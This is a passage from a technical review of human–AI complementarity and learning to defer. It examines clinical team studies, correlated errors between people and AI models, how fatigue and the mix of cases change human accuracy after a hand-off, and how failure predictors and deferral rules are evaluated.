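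### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven sets of clinical decisions. In the table, the last two columns are again calculated from their counts.

| Task | AI | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | Perfect choice | Disagreements where the team followed the right party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% | 49% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% | 55% |
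| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 52% |
| Inflamed lesions on endoscopy | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 56% |
| Ulcerative colitis on endoscopy | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% | 58% |
| Colorectal lesions on endoscopy | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 69% |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 86% |

In all seven studies, always choosing the better of the human's and the AI's answers would have beaten the stronger party by 9 to 16 points. Only the last three teams achieved complementarity, meaning they outperformed both the human and the AI working alone. In the other four studies, the AI was the stronger party and Human Correction did not hold. Algorithmic Correction held in all seven.

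Clinicians in the four unsuccessful teams often overruled the AI and were usually wrong to. The radiologists reading knee scans kept their own answer in 440 of the 507 disagreements, and clinicians in the other three teams did so in 68% to 74% of theirs. These counts, from Campagner and colleagues, suggest a different problem from the "dominance trap" they describe, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. A stronger AI makes Human Correction harder even if it discourages nobody, because it is more likely to be right in any given disagreement. Someone who keeps their own answer regardless will then be wrong more often than right. The radiologists kept 91% of the answers they should have kept and 84% of those they should have changed, so they could barely tell the two apart.

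The studies have two weaknesses as evidence about real teams. Five of them used a simulated AI, so the overlap between its errors and the clinicians' may reflect how the researchers built it. All seven compare a clinician's first answer with a second answer given after advice, and some of the improvement might come from looking twice. In the colorectal study, the clinicians ended up right on 245 of the 1,371 decisions that they and the AI had both initially got wrong, which they could not have done just by choosing between the two initial answers. A comparison group that looked twice without advice would show how much of the improvement came from the AI.

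### Lucky guesses

Part of the gap between a team and its ceiling may be impossible to close. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right on about half of the AI's errors. In the thousand cases of section 1, the AI got 150 wrong. Coin flips would match the correct answer on about 75 of those, so a perfect choice between the AI and the coin would score about 92.5%, 7.5 points more than the AI alone. No failure predictor could gain any of those points, because nothing about a case shows how the coin will land. The cases that only the person got right include lucky guesses like these as well as cases where the person knew something the AI didn't.

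Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people and four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, whether photographs of things like damaged goods were real or AI-generated. On fakes from the generator whose images were hardest to detect, the models caught 5.9% on average and people caught 48.5%. The people's rate is about what guessing would produce, so their higher score doesn't show that they would be valuable partners on these images.

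Other differences reflected real knowledge. One fake showed burnt toast served next to freshly diced tomatoes. All four models confidently called it real, while one participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way. But people called 51% of the real receipts fake, often because of ordinary creases and warping, whereas the best model was right on 90% of receipts, real and fake together. A failure predictor can learn patterns like these.

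### How far the errors overlap

Two parties' error rates and the correlation between their errors fix how often both are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this relation for pairs of AI models, but it holds for any two parties:

share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated. In the thousand cases, the AI is wrong on 15% and the person on 20%, so if their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 3% of cases. In the table, both are wrong on 4%, which implies a correlation of only 0.07.

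Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of human committees and AI models on their oversight tasks, which implies more overlap than the example above assumed. At that correlation, the person and the AI would both be wrong on 89 of the thousand cases instead of 40. The cases that only the person gets right would fall from 110 to 61, and the best possible score from 96% to 91%.

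In the faked-evidence study, Tan and colleagues found lower correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between people and individual models. Random mistakes by either also lower the correlation, so a low one isn't proof that they differ in useful ways.

Differences between whole types of task are better evidence, because slips mostly average out. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected short questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%). Eighteen recent models showed the reverse, scoring 98% on the mathematical questions and 83% on the visual ones. Across 19 narrower types of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the types people found harder tended to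 be easier for models.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and they scored the models on a subset of the questions people answered, so the ordering is more informative than the percentages. Still, the ordering supports a simple hand-off rule of assigning counting to people and logic to the AI. It also supports estimating each party's errors separately, as does the finding that questions all four human raters solved were no easier for the models than questions three of the four solved.

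Failures were harder to predict within a type of question. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail close variants of it. A predictor could therefore learn that a model is weak at counting objects, but would have trouble identifying which pictures the model will miscount.

### Errors that AI models share

A second AI system costs far less than a person, but two AI systems compensate for each other's errors less well than a person and an AI do. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.60 between Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Always choosing the better of those two models' answers scored about 75%, compared with 78% to 79% for always choosing the better answer between either model and people. In the faked-evidence study, the four models' correctness correlated at 0.66 to 0.84. All four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, about four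 times the 9.9% expected if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

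Mixing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers on the internal activity of 15 open models to detect which claims each model treated as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because even unrelated errors coincide at a rate of p₁p₂, the product of the two models' error rates, and a partner from another family may have a higher error rate.

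*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) demonstrates that correlations between pairs also do not determine how often a larger committee fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong on 20% of cases and every pair is wrong together on 10%. All three might fail together on 10% of cases or on none, so the only way to find out is to count the cases where all three fail.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measured how often copies of a language model make the same mistake in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players rely on each other's hints. In the study's version, each player privately followed one of two conventions. Under one, a hint about color meant "play this card" and a hint about rank meant "keep these", and under the other the meanings were swapped. The models read the first two rounds of 250 games and had to infer each player's convention.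 For four Claude models, three copies of the same model all misread the same player 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 3.5 times.

The table compares the weakest and strongest models on players who had received at least one hint. Hints were the only evidence of the players' convention.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
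|---|---|---|
| One copy wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three copies wrong | 16% | 9% |
| All three wrong if errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| Independent observers that three copies are worth | 1.64 | 1.11 |

The last row gives the number of independent observers, each as accurate as one copy, that would all fail together as often as the copies did. It equals the logarithm of the joint failure rate divided by the logarithm of the single error rate. Three copies of Opus 5.5 were equivalent to barely more than one independent observer. When one copy misread a player who had received a hint, the other three sampled copies made the same mistake 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. The stronger model made fewer random errors but still made systematic ones. Giving it 13 times as much text to reason with didn't make it more accurate.

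If a model makes the same mistake every time it answers a question, it will appear certain of that mistake under confidence measures based on how often its repeated answers agree, like the one in the fact-checking test in section 4. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different models also share mistakes, and that more accurate models agree more when both are wrong. But an outside failure predictor can learn these errors because they are systematic.

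People share errors too, so a committee of people has blind spots of its own. Beaumaster and Schrater found shared errors in three existing collections of human judgments. Three people labeling small photographs were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. When people judged emotions or forecast events, the figure was 2.7 times.

### Overlapping information

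An AI's advice can make a person's errors more like its own. In Shi and colleagues' study, committees of unaided raters were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, this fell to 20.6%, although accuracy rose on the questions Sonnet got right. The comparison doesn't establish that the assistance caused the change, but the pattern is what one would expect if people adopted the AI's mistakes.

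*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how shared information can have this effect. In its model, a person and an AI each see some of a pool of independent clues about an unknown quantity, and each averages the clues it sees. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Each party's ability is its precision (1 divided by the variance of its errors), which grows with the number of clues it sees.

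Someone who allowed for the overlap could only gain from the AI's estimate. The person in the model instead shows correlation neglect, which means treating the two estimates as independent and so counting shared clues twice, much as the radiologists in section 6 did. The average squared error is then

1/T + 2λτ/T²

where τ is the AI's precision and T is the sum of the AI's precision, the person's precision and the precision of what was known beforehand. The second term is the penalty for overlap.

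Suppose the person's precision and the prior precision are both 1, so the person's error alone is 0.50. With an overlap of 67%, an AI with a precision of 0.5 raises the error to 0.51, so the person would do better without it. An AI with a precision of 1 lowers the error to 0.48, below the 0.50 that either would have alone.

| Share of the AI's clues that the person already has | AI precision at which the team beats both parties (person = 1) |
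|---|---|
| 45% | Up to 1.55 |
| 67% | 0.68 to 1.10 |
| 85% | None |

The more a person and an AI rely on the same information, the narrower the range of AI ability in which they do better together than either does alone. A weak AI adds too little new information to make up for counting the shared information twice, and a strong AI does better without the person. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mostly on the task, because a better AI drawing on the same sources picks up new and familiar clues in about the same proportion. If so, AI will eventually become too strong on each task for the pairing to help, unless people learn to combine the evidence better or bring information the AI can't get.

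The model has no direct implications for hand-offs because it treats every case as equally hard, which leaves no basis for sending different cases to different parties. It also does not estimate how large the overlap is in practice, which Amin and colleagues leave for others to measure.

### What remains as AI improves

Even someone who always chose correctly between a person's answer and an AI system's could improve on the AI's accuracy by no more than its error rate. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model that Kelly and colleagues tested, answered incorrectly on 2.2% of attempts. A person could therefore add at most 2.2 percentage points, even though these questions were chosen to be easy for people and hard for models.

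Combining people and AI can offer more potential gain on harder tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI was about 19 points more accurate than people, and only the people were right on 8.9% of items. But routing items by confidence gained only 0.4 points. The potential gain was larger with Shi and colleagues' committees, which were nearly as accurate as the AI. Yet across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and other settings, the best routing rules averaged 0.3 points below the more accurate of the two.

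The gain also becomes harder to achieve as the AI improves, because false alarms start to outnumber real errors. Suppose a failure predictor catches half of the AI's errors but also flags 10% of its correct answers, and a person who is right 90% of the time takes over every flagged case.

| | AI right on 850 of 1,000 | AI right on 980 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors flagged | 75 | 10 |
| Correct answers flagged | 85 | 98 |
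| Errors the person fixes | 67.5 | 9 |
| Correct answers the person spoils | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| Net change | +59 | −0.8 |

The same predictor and the same person produce a large gain with the weaker AI but a small loss with the stronger one. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, handing cases from the stronger AI to the person would still gain about four correct answers. That would remove a fifth of the remaining errors, which could be well worthwhile if each one is a missed cancer.

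### Data that would settle the question

Most studies report only the accuracy of each party and of the team. Publishing the counts of all eight reliance patterns would show whether a team with disappointing results lacked opportunities or failed to use them. The AI should be a real, current system, and the cases should be an ordinary sample of the work, not cases chosen because they are hard for models.

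Researchers would also need each person to answer some cases more than once, some time apart and without advice. If a radiologist is right both times on cases the AI gets wrong, a predictor could probably learn that difference. If the second answers are right no more often than chance, the apparent room for improvement over the AI was luck. None of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analyzed included such repeats, so it is unclear how much of the 14-point gap between the AI and the ceiling in the knee study anyone could have closed.

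## Does a person's accuracy hold once cases are handed over?

Evidence that a radiologist reliably gets right the scans that an AI system gets wrong usually comes from ordinary work, in which the radiologist read every kind of scan. Once a hand-off begins, the radiologist reads only the scans that the system passes on. Most methods assume that this change doesn't affect the radiologist's accuracy. The standard deferral loss in section 3, for instance, treats the person's chance of being right on a given case as independent of which other cases arrive and what the person knows about why they arrived.

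### The break-even point

Suppose the AI system in the thousand cases of section 1 hands a person 200 cases, of which it would have got 110 (55%) right. It therefore gets 740 right among the 800 it keeps. The team's result then depends on how many of the 200 the person gets right.

| Person's accuracy on the 200 cases | Right answers from the person | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 150 | 89% |
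| 65% | 130 | 87% |
| 55% | 110 | 85% |
| 45% | 90 | 83% |

At 75% the hand-off gains 4 points over the AI alone, and at 55% it gains nothing. In general,

gain = share handed over × (person's accuracy − machine's accuracy)

with both accuracies measured on the cases handed over. The break-even point is therefore the machine's own accuracy on those cases. If each consultation also carries a penalty of 0.05, it rises by 5 points, to 60%.

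The person in the example scores 80% overall but 75% on the cases that are hard for the machine. This drop doesn't harm the plan, because such cases are often harder for people too, and past records show by how much. The danger is a further drop that begins only once cases are handed over, which no test on recorded answers can detect.

### Lopsided sets of deferred cases

One possible cause of such a fall is the mix of cases the person receives. A classifier trained on few examples of a class tends to be less confident about it and so defers those cases more often. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested this with selective prediction, the two-model comparison and the 2023 loss of Mozannar and colleagues. On chest X-rays, where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, the three rules deferred 10% of all images but 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed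 lung.

If the test images had the same mix as the training images, collapsed lungs would make up 12% to 16% of the images the radiologist received. That is several times their usual share, but most of the images would still be of the common class. Results were more extreme on other datasets, but only after the researchers made one class artificially scarce by removing training examples of it. With galaxy images, this raised that class's share of the deferred cases from about half to about 90% under two of the rules, and from 46% to 67% under the two-model comparison.

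Pesenti and colleagues tested how such sets affect people by having 226 online participants each sort 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. Participants read in the instructions that an AI model had referred these images to a person. One group saw equal numbers of each class, and each of the other two saw a set that was 90% one class. All the images came from the same two pools, and nobody learned whether their answers were right. In the table, the 78% and 65% for non-smooth galaxies are calculated from the other reported averages.

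| Set of images | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Accuracy on the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | 65% | 66% |

People did worse on whichever class of galaxy was more common in their set, with odds of a correct answer roughly half those in the balanced set. They seem to have told the two classes apart about equally well in every set, since the plain average of the two class accuracies barely changed (75%, 74% and 72%). They did worse on the common class mainly because they gave the rarer answer too often. By these figures, participants who saw 90% smooth galaxies called only about 57% of the images smooth.

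If participants had kept their balanced-set accuracy on each class, they would have scored about 73% on the mostly smooth set and 77% on the mostly non-smooth one. The lopsided mix therefore lowered their scores by about 8 and 11 points, respectively. In the break-even example, a loss of that size would lower the person's accuracy from 75% to between 64% and 67% and cut the team's gain from 4 points to about 2.

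### Prevalence or expectation?

Psychologists have described two effects that could cause opposite errors when one class dominates a set of cases. In the prevalence effect, known from visual search, people miss targets more often when targets are rare, as when airport screeners see thousands of harmless bags, so people would do worse on the rarer class. In the test-taker's effect, known from exams, a student who has answered "C" four times in a row starts to doubt the fifth "C" because they expect the right answers to be mixed. This effect would make people worse on the dominant class, as happened here.

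Pesenti and colleagues looked for further evidence in how accurate participants were when they switched answers. In the lopsided sets, the longer the run of identical answers before a switch, the more likely the new answer was to be wrong. The balanced set showed no such decline in accuracy. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory, and it is weaker evidence than it seems. Long runs in a lopsided set are mostly runs of the common answer, so the switch that follows is usually to the rare answer, which is usually wrong. Someone who judged every image separately, with no expectations, would show the same decline.

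The table is better evidence that expectations mattered. The participants had studied six examples of each class beforehand, which may have suggested an even split, and without feedback they couldn't discover the real split. Their accuracy didn't change between the first 50 images and the last. A professional who knows that most deferred cases are harmless might show the prevalence effect instead. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people the real split as a remedy but did not test it, and it could therefore replace one bias with the other.

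### What to tell the person

A system that hands a case to a person can tell them that the AI deferred it, show them the AI's answer, do both, or do neither. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested these options on 198 people who looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each person saw 80 images that the AI had deferred, and the researchers chose them so that the AI's answer was right on half. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the reported averages.

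| | AI's answer hidden | AI's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice that the AI deferred | 58.4% | about 57% |
| Notice that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The notice helped, perhaps because people inferred that the image was difficult and looked harder, but the experiment didn't record how long they looked. Showing the AI's answer without the notice raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the AI got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it got wrong. People already agreed with most of the AI's correct answers, so seeing those answers could change fewer minds.

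By these figures, showing the AI's answer does harm only if the AI is wrong on more than 37% of the deferred cases. The experiment's 50% error rate overstates the harm, because the AI was wrong on 42% of the images it deferred. At 42%, the loss from showing its answer is about 0.7 points instead of 1.8.

By the same adjustment, participants who received no message would score about 60% on the AI's actual mix of deferred images, only slightly above the AI's own 57.7%. A notice worth 3.5 points would then matter more than the advantage of asking a person. These participants were newcomers, and experienced volunteers might have a larger advantage. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to carry over to other tasks or to experts. The two specialists they tested also did better with the notice, though they responded somewhat differently to the other messages.

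In another experiment, knowing about the hand-off made no difference to accuracy. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023), 196 people identified objects in distorted photographs selected by a comparison of two models. People who knew that the AI was delegating images were right 84.5% of the time, and those who worked on images from the same pool without knowing this were right 83.7% of the time, a difference well within chance.

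The two results are compatible because the studies handed over different kinds of images. The rule in the Serengeti study deferred images on which the AI was unsure, so the notice warned people that the image might be hard. Hemmer and colleagues used a rule that passed on images predicted to be easier for people than for the AI, so there was less to warn about.

Hemmer and colleagues conclude that delegation improves performance because a control group scored only 67.1%. But that group saw randomly selected images, while the delegated images were selected by a rule to suit people. Their comparison does show that the rule was effective. The AI would have scored 60% on the delegated images, and the team reached 80.0% overall, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. People outscored the AI by 24 points on the delegated images, so even a large fall in human accuracy would have left a gain.

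Both delegation groups also reported more satisfaction with the task (about 3.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.35) and more confidence in their own ability. People who didn't know about the delegation reported the same increase, so the easier images are the likely cause. Satisfaction and confidence could fall when a machine keeps the easy cases and leaves people with the ones that everyone finds hard.

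Neither experiment compared people's accuracy on deferred cases with a forecast made from their earlier work. The fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues in section 6 did, and its designs came within 1.6 points of their predicted accuracy. That is the best evidence here that accuracy can hold, at least for online participants across 30 statements.

If the message changes people's answers, a system should choose the message and the deferral rule together. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, train a model on past interactions to predict the outcome of every combination of three choices: whether to ask the person, what to show them, and how to combine the two answers. The system then favors the combination with the lowest expected loss.

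Suppose that on some kind of case the AI alone would be wrong 30% of the time, a person who sees its answer would be wrong 27% of the time, and a person who doesn't see it would be wrong 22% of the time. If consulting a person adds a penalty equal to 5 percentage points of error, the best choice is to ask the person and hide the answer, for a total of 27. If the penalty rises to 10, that total becomes 32, so the AI should decide alone. The model doesn't need retraining when the penalty changes. In tests that included recorded work by radiologists, the method did as well as or better than the alternatives. It requires past data in which people saw the different messages on similar cases, which few organizations have collected.

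### Accuracy over a working day

Human accuracy can also vary with the time of day, regardless of which cases the machine defers. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the radiologist correctly clears, was 82.74% in the early morning, 71.70% in the late morning, above 81% in the middle of the afternoon and 74% towards evening. The study found no clear change in how well the radiologists located cancers. The figures apparently compare different radiologists at different hours, so they don't show that any one radiologist's specificity fell by 11 points in a morning. In addition, a third of the test cases were malignant, far more than in real screening.

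In real screening, the change is much smaller, and for healthy women it goes in the opposite direction. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (*Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, 2021) analyzed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway according to each reading's position in an uninterrupted batch.

| Position in the batch | Sensitivity (cancers flagged) | Specificity (healthy women cleared) |
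|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 94.8% |
| 60th | 87.7% | 95.2% |
| 150th | 85.9% | 95.9% |

Readers became less inclined to flag anything as a batch went on. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the prevalence effect may be part of the reason, since a reader who has just seen a hundred normal images expects another. At the 150th position, readers flagged 0.3 fewer cancers per thousand readings than at the 10th, but they also raised 11 fewer false alarms. A deferral system that counts all errors equally would therefore score radiologists as more accurate later in a batch, and send them more cases just as they become more likely to miss a cancer. The sensitivity figures also leave out cancers that both readers missed.

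The direction of the change varies between settings, so no single fatigue curve fits them all. *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting* (Becker, Woo and colleagues, 2024) found slightly more suspicious scores later in the day across 35,004 readings, but the average rose by only 0.005 points per hour. The Radiological Society of North America (2022) reported that less experienced radiologists recalled more women for further tests when they read 3D mammograms later in the day, but those with more than five years' experience did not. *Fatigue in radiology*, a 2019 review by Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, found that very little research connects measures of fatigue to actual errors.

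### Deferral that allows for fatigue

Two methods from 2026 let the person's accuracy vary. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, published in April, keep a count, ρ, of the cases the person has handled in a session. Accuracy first rises to a peak as the person warms up, and then falls according to

accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + exp(k(ρ − ρ₀)))

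where ρ₀ is the workload at which half the decline has happened and k is how steep the decline is. In one of their example settings, the peak is 100%, the base 70% and k is 0.1. In a session of 200 cases ρ₀ is then 75, so the person is right about 98% of the time after 50 deferred cases, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

Each case handed to the person makes them less reliable on later ones, so the system can't judge cases one at a time. If the person is 10 points more accurate than the machine on a case, but taking it would lower their accuracy by 0.2 points on each of the next 60, the machine should answer, because the total loss of 12 points is larger than the gain. The method learns these tradeoffs by reinforcement learning over whole sessions, with a penalty that keeps the number of deferrals within set limits.

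The system's accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than the best competing method's on four image datasets. The advantage depended on how quickly the simulated person tired. On one dataset, when the system trained on the same fatigue pattern it later faced, it led by 0.8 points with a person who stayed accurate and by 5.0 with one who tired rapidly. The simulated person's accuracy there could fall as low as 40% to 50%, a far steeper decline than in Norway, so the 0.8-point lead is probably closer to what a screening program could expect.

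Mou and colleagues' method doesn't assume any particular curve. Their main version uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. For each new case, the network receives the image and whether the person's most recent checked answer was right. It learns about the person only from deferred cases, because the person doesn't answer the others. A simpler version learns a separate deferral score for each position in the session.

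The tests of both versions used accuracy curves from three real people who had labeled small photographs. Compared with a system that ignores time, the recurrent network raised the team's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points. Most of this gain came from learning when in a session each person usually becomes less accurate, since the gains were still 3.0, 2.1 and 0.9 points without any feedback on the person's answers. Feedback helped somewhat more when the person departed from their usual pattern, adding about 0.6 points during an unexpected 15-point drop in one person's accuracy.

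Both methods rely on simulated experts, whose accuracy is set by the curve regardless of how hard the image is. Mou and colleagues also replayed the three people's real answers, 200 from each, and found similar gains, although the smallest could be due to chance. But those people had labeled every image they received, and no machine had chosen which images to send them. The replay supports the idea that accuracy drifts, but it doesn't show whether the hand-off itself changes accuracy.

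The two methods also differ in how sending fewer cases helps a tired person. Zhang and colleagues assume that fatigue comes only from deferred cases, so the system can reduce it by deferring less. In Mou and colleagues' experiments, accuracy depends only on the time, so withholding cases can avoid the person's bad periods but not prevent them. A system that stops deferring also stops collecting data on the person and may not detect a recovery, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check.

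### Adapting to the machine's habits

People may also learn what kinds of cases the machine usually sends them. Pesenti and colleagues describe a hypothetical airport screener whose machine keeps deferring scans of pointed but harmless objects. The screener learns to wave them through, and then waves through a knife. Because the deferrals have changed how the screener judges scans, the machine's estimate of the screener's accuracy, learned from earlier decisions, is out of date. Their experiment, which used 150 images and gave no feedback, was poorly suited to detecting such a shortcut.

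There is even less evidence on the loss of skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool disengaged and stopped improving. Those recruiters received advice on cases they judged themselves, whereas a hand-off takes some kinds of case away entirely. The person could lose practice on those cases or get more practice on the difficult ones.

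### An experiment that would settle it

To settle the question, researchers could compare people's accuracy on the same cases in two settings. A trained deferral rule would select the cases to hand over, and the researchers would record the accuracy it predicts for each person. One randomly chosen group of professionals would then see those cases scattered through their full workload, unaware of the selection. Another group would receive only those cases, as a hand-off. Any difference in accuracy on the shared cases would be the effect of the hand-off, which the galaxy and photograph experiments do not isolate. Other groups could also receive a notice, the AI's answer or a description of the mix of cases.

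Detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70% would take about 1,250 judgments in each group, and more in practice because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. The experiment should also last for weeks, so that people have time to learn how the machine behaves.

An organization that already uses a hand-off can check this more easily by having the machine keep a hidden record of its own answer to every case it defers. As the correct answers come in, the organization can compare the person's accuracy on those cases with the machine's, and stop handing over any kind of case on which the person no longer does better.

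## How failure predictors are tested

An organization that has started using a hand-off can check whether it works by keeping a hidden record of the machine's answers. Most published tests are run before that stage, on stored data. Researchers differ on what counts as success, so a method can pass one test and fail another. Some measure how well a predictor finds errors. Others measure how accurate the answers are after a rule has divided the cases between the person and the machine. A few give the cases to people and check whether the team does better than the person or the machine alone.

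### Three levels of test

The simplest test looks only at the predictor. Take the rule from section 8 that flags 200 of the thousand cases. The machine is wrong on 90 of them, out of 150 errors in total, so

precision = 90 / 200 = 45%

recall = 90 / 150 = 60%

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of errors that the rule catches. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.51. All three change with the number of cases the rule flags. The AUROC from section 4 covers every possible cutoff, so researchers can use it to compare predictors before anyone decides how many cases to hand over. Calibration matters when a system compares the machine's risk of error with the person's.

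Unlike these measures of the machine's errors, a test of the hand-off rule takes the person's answers into account. It measures the combined accuracy of the machine's answers on the cases it keeps and the person's answers on the rest, at each level of coverage. If the person gets 75% of the flagged cases right, accuracy rises from 85% to 89%, as in section 8. The rule catches 60% of the machine's errors but gains only 4 of the 11 points that perfect routing would. On the flagged cases, the person fixes 65 of the machine's 90 errors but replaces 25 of its 110 correct answers with wrong ones.

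A second rule that flags the same number of cases could be better at finding errors and worse for the team.

| | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Machine errors among them | 90 | 110 |
| Precision | 45% | 55% |
| Recall | 60% | 73% |
| F1 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Errors the person fixes | 65 | 70 |
| Correct answers the person spoils | 25 | 40 |
| Team's accuracy | 89% | 88% |

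The second rule catches all 40 cases that neither party gets right. This improves its precision and recall, but the person can't fix any of those cases. The rule also hands over more cases that only the machine would have got right. Something similar happened in the fruit-catching game in section 2, where a predictor's F1 score rose and the agent's reward fell.

The 89% still assumes that the person does as well after the hand-off as in the stored answers. A test of the team avoids this assumption. It gives people the flagged cases and compares the team's results with those of the person alone and the AI alone. If the person's performance on those cases fell to the break-even point in section 8, the gain would disappear, but the rule's precision and recall would stay the same. Both comparisons are necessary because the teams in section 6's meta-analyses usually beat people alone but not the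 better of the person and the AI. The choice of measure also affected whether the lessons in section 5 appeared to work. An earlier study found no effect on team accuracy, but a later one found that the lessons improved people's predictions of an AI system's failures.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues used two of these levels. They chose the settings of their two random forests by F1 score, measured against the labels they had inferred from disagreements, and then judged the hand-off by the reward it earned in the game. Checking the reward as well was sensible, because a high F1 score on inferred labels could mean only that the forests had learned the labeling rules' mistakes. But the driver was simulated, so the experiment could not test a real team.

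### What coverage leaves out

A machine's accuracy on the cases it keeps is easily mistaken for the team's accuracy, which also depends on the cases sent to a person. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* describes a system that scores eye scans for signs of active retinal disease. Its developers tried sending scans with middling scores to a person. The system kept 323 of 412 scans, a coverage of 78.4%, and was 92.3% accurate on them.

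The policy deferred 89 scans and caught 36 of the system's 61 errors, for a recall of 59% and a precision of about 40%. These numbers are close to those of the first rule above, but they don't include a reviewer's answers on the deferred scans. The system had been right on 53 of the 89, so a reviewer would have to be right on more than 60% of them to improve on it. The evaluation describes the 92.3% as a tradeoff between coverage and reliability, not an improvement in performance.

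The share of cases a system hands over to a person is an even weaker measure of success. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Takes the Lead?* that an AI agent may involve a person often because the person is better placed to act, or because the agent can't do the task. To tell these reasons apart, they built a maze in which an agent and a person each control a figure and either figure can reach the target. The agent decides which of the two moves each turn. The researchers controlled whose route was shorter by choosing the starting positions.

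In the first test, each model worked alone. GPT 5.6 Sol solved all 50 mazes, and Command R, a weaker model, solved 22%. With a human partner, GPT 5.6 Sol gave the person the first move in 82.5% of games where the person's route was shorter, and in none of the others. Command R gave the person roughly 60% to 65% of moves, regardless of who was closer. The experiment is small, and the four human players were among the paper's authors, but the design is useful for testing any hand-off rule because it measures each party's ability first and then checks whether the rule responds when the advantage shifts from one party to the other.

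### Stored answers and simulated experts

Most tests of learning to defer use a few public datasets that include human answers. Pesenti and colleagues describe the four most common ones.

| Dataset | Task | Human answers | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Sort small photographs into ten classes | People's labels for 10,000 test images | The original label |
| Galaxy Zoo | Decide whether a galaxy is smooth | 30 per image | Majority vote |
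| Hate Speech | Sort about 25,000 tweets into hateful, offensive or neither | 3 per tweet | Majority vote |
| Chest X-rays | Detect four kinds of abnormality | Expert readings | A label supplied with the data |

A majority vote can overstate a person's accuracy when that person is one of the voters. If three people answered a yes-or-no question by flipping coins, each would agree with the majority 75% of the time. With 30 people, the figure would be 57%. The hate speech data therefore probably overstate how accurate an annotator is, which makes handing tweets to people look better than it is. CIFAR-10H avoids this problem because its correct answers don't depend on the vote. However, people are right on about 95% of its images, so a predictor has few human errors to learn from.

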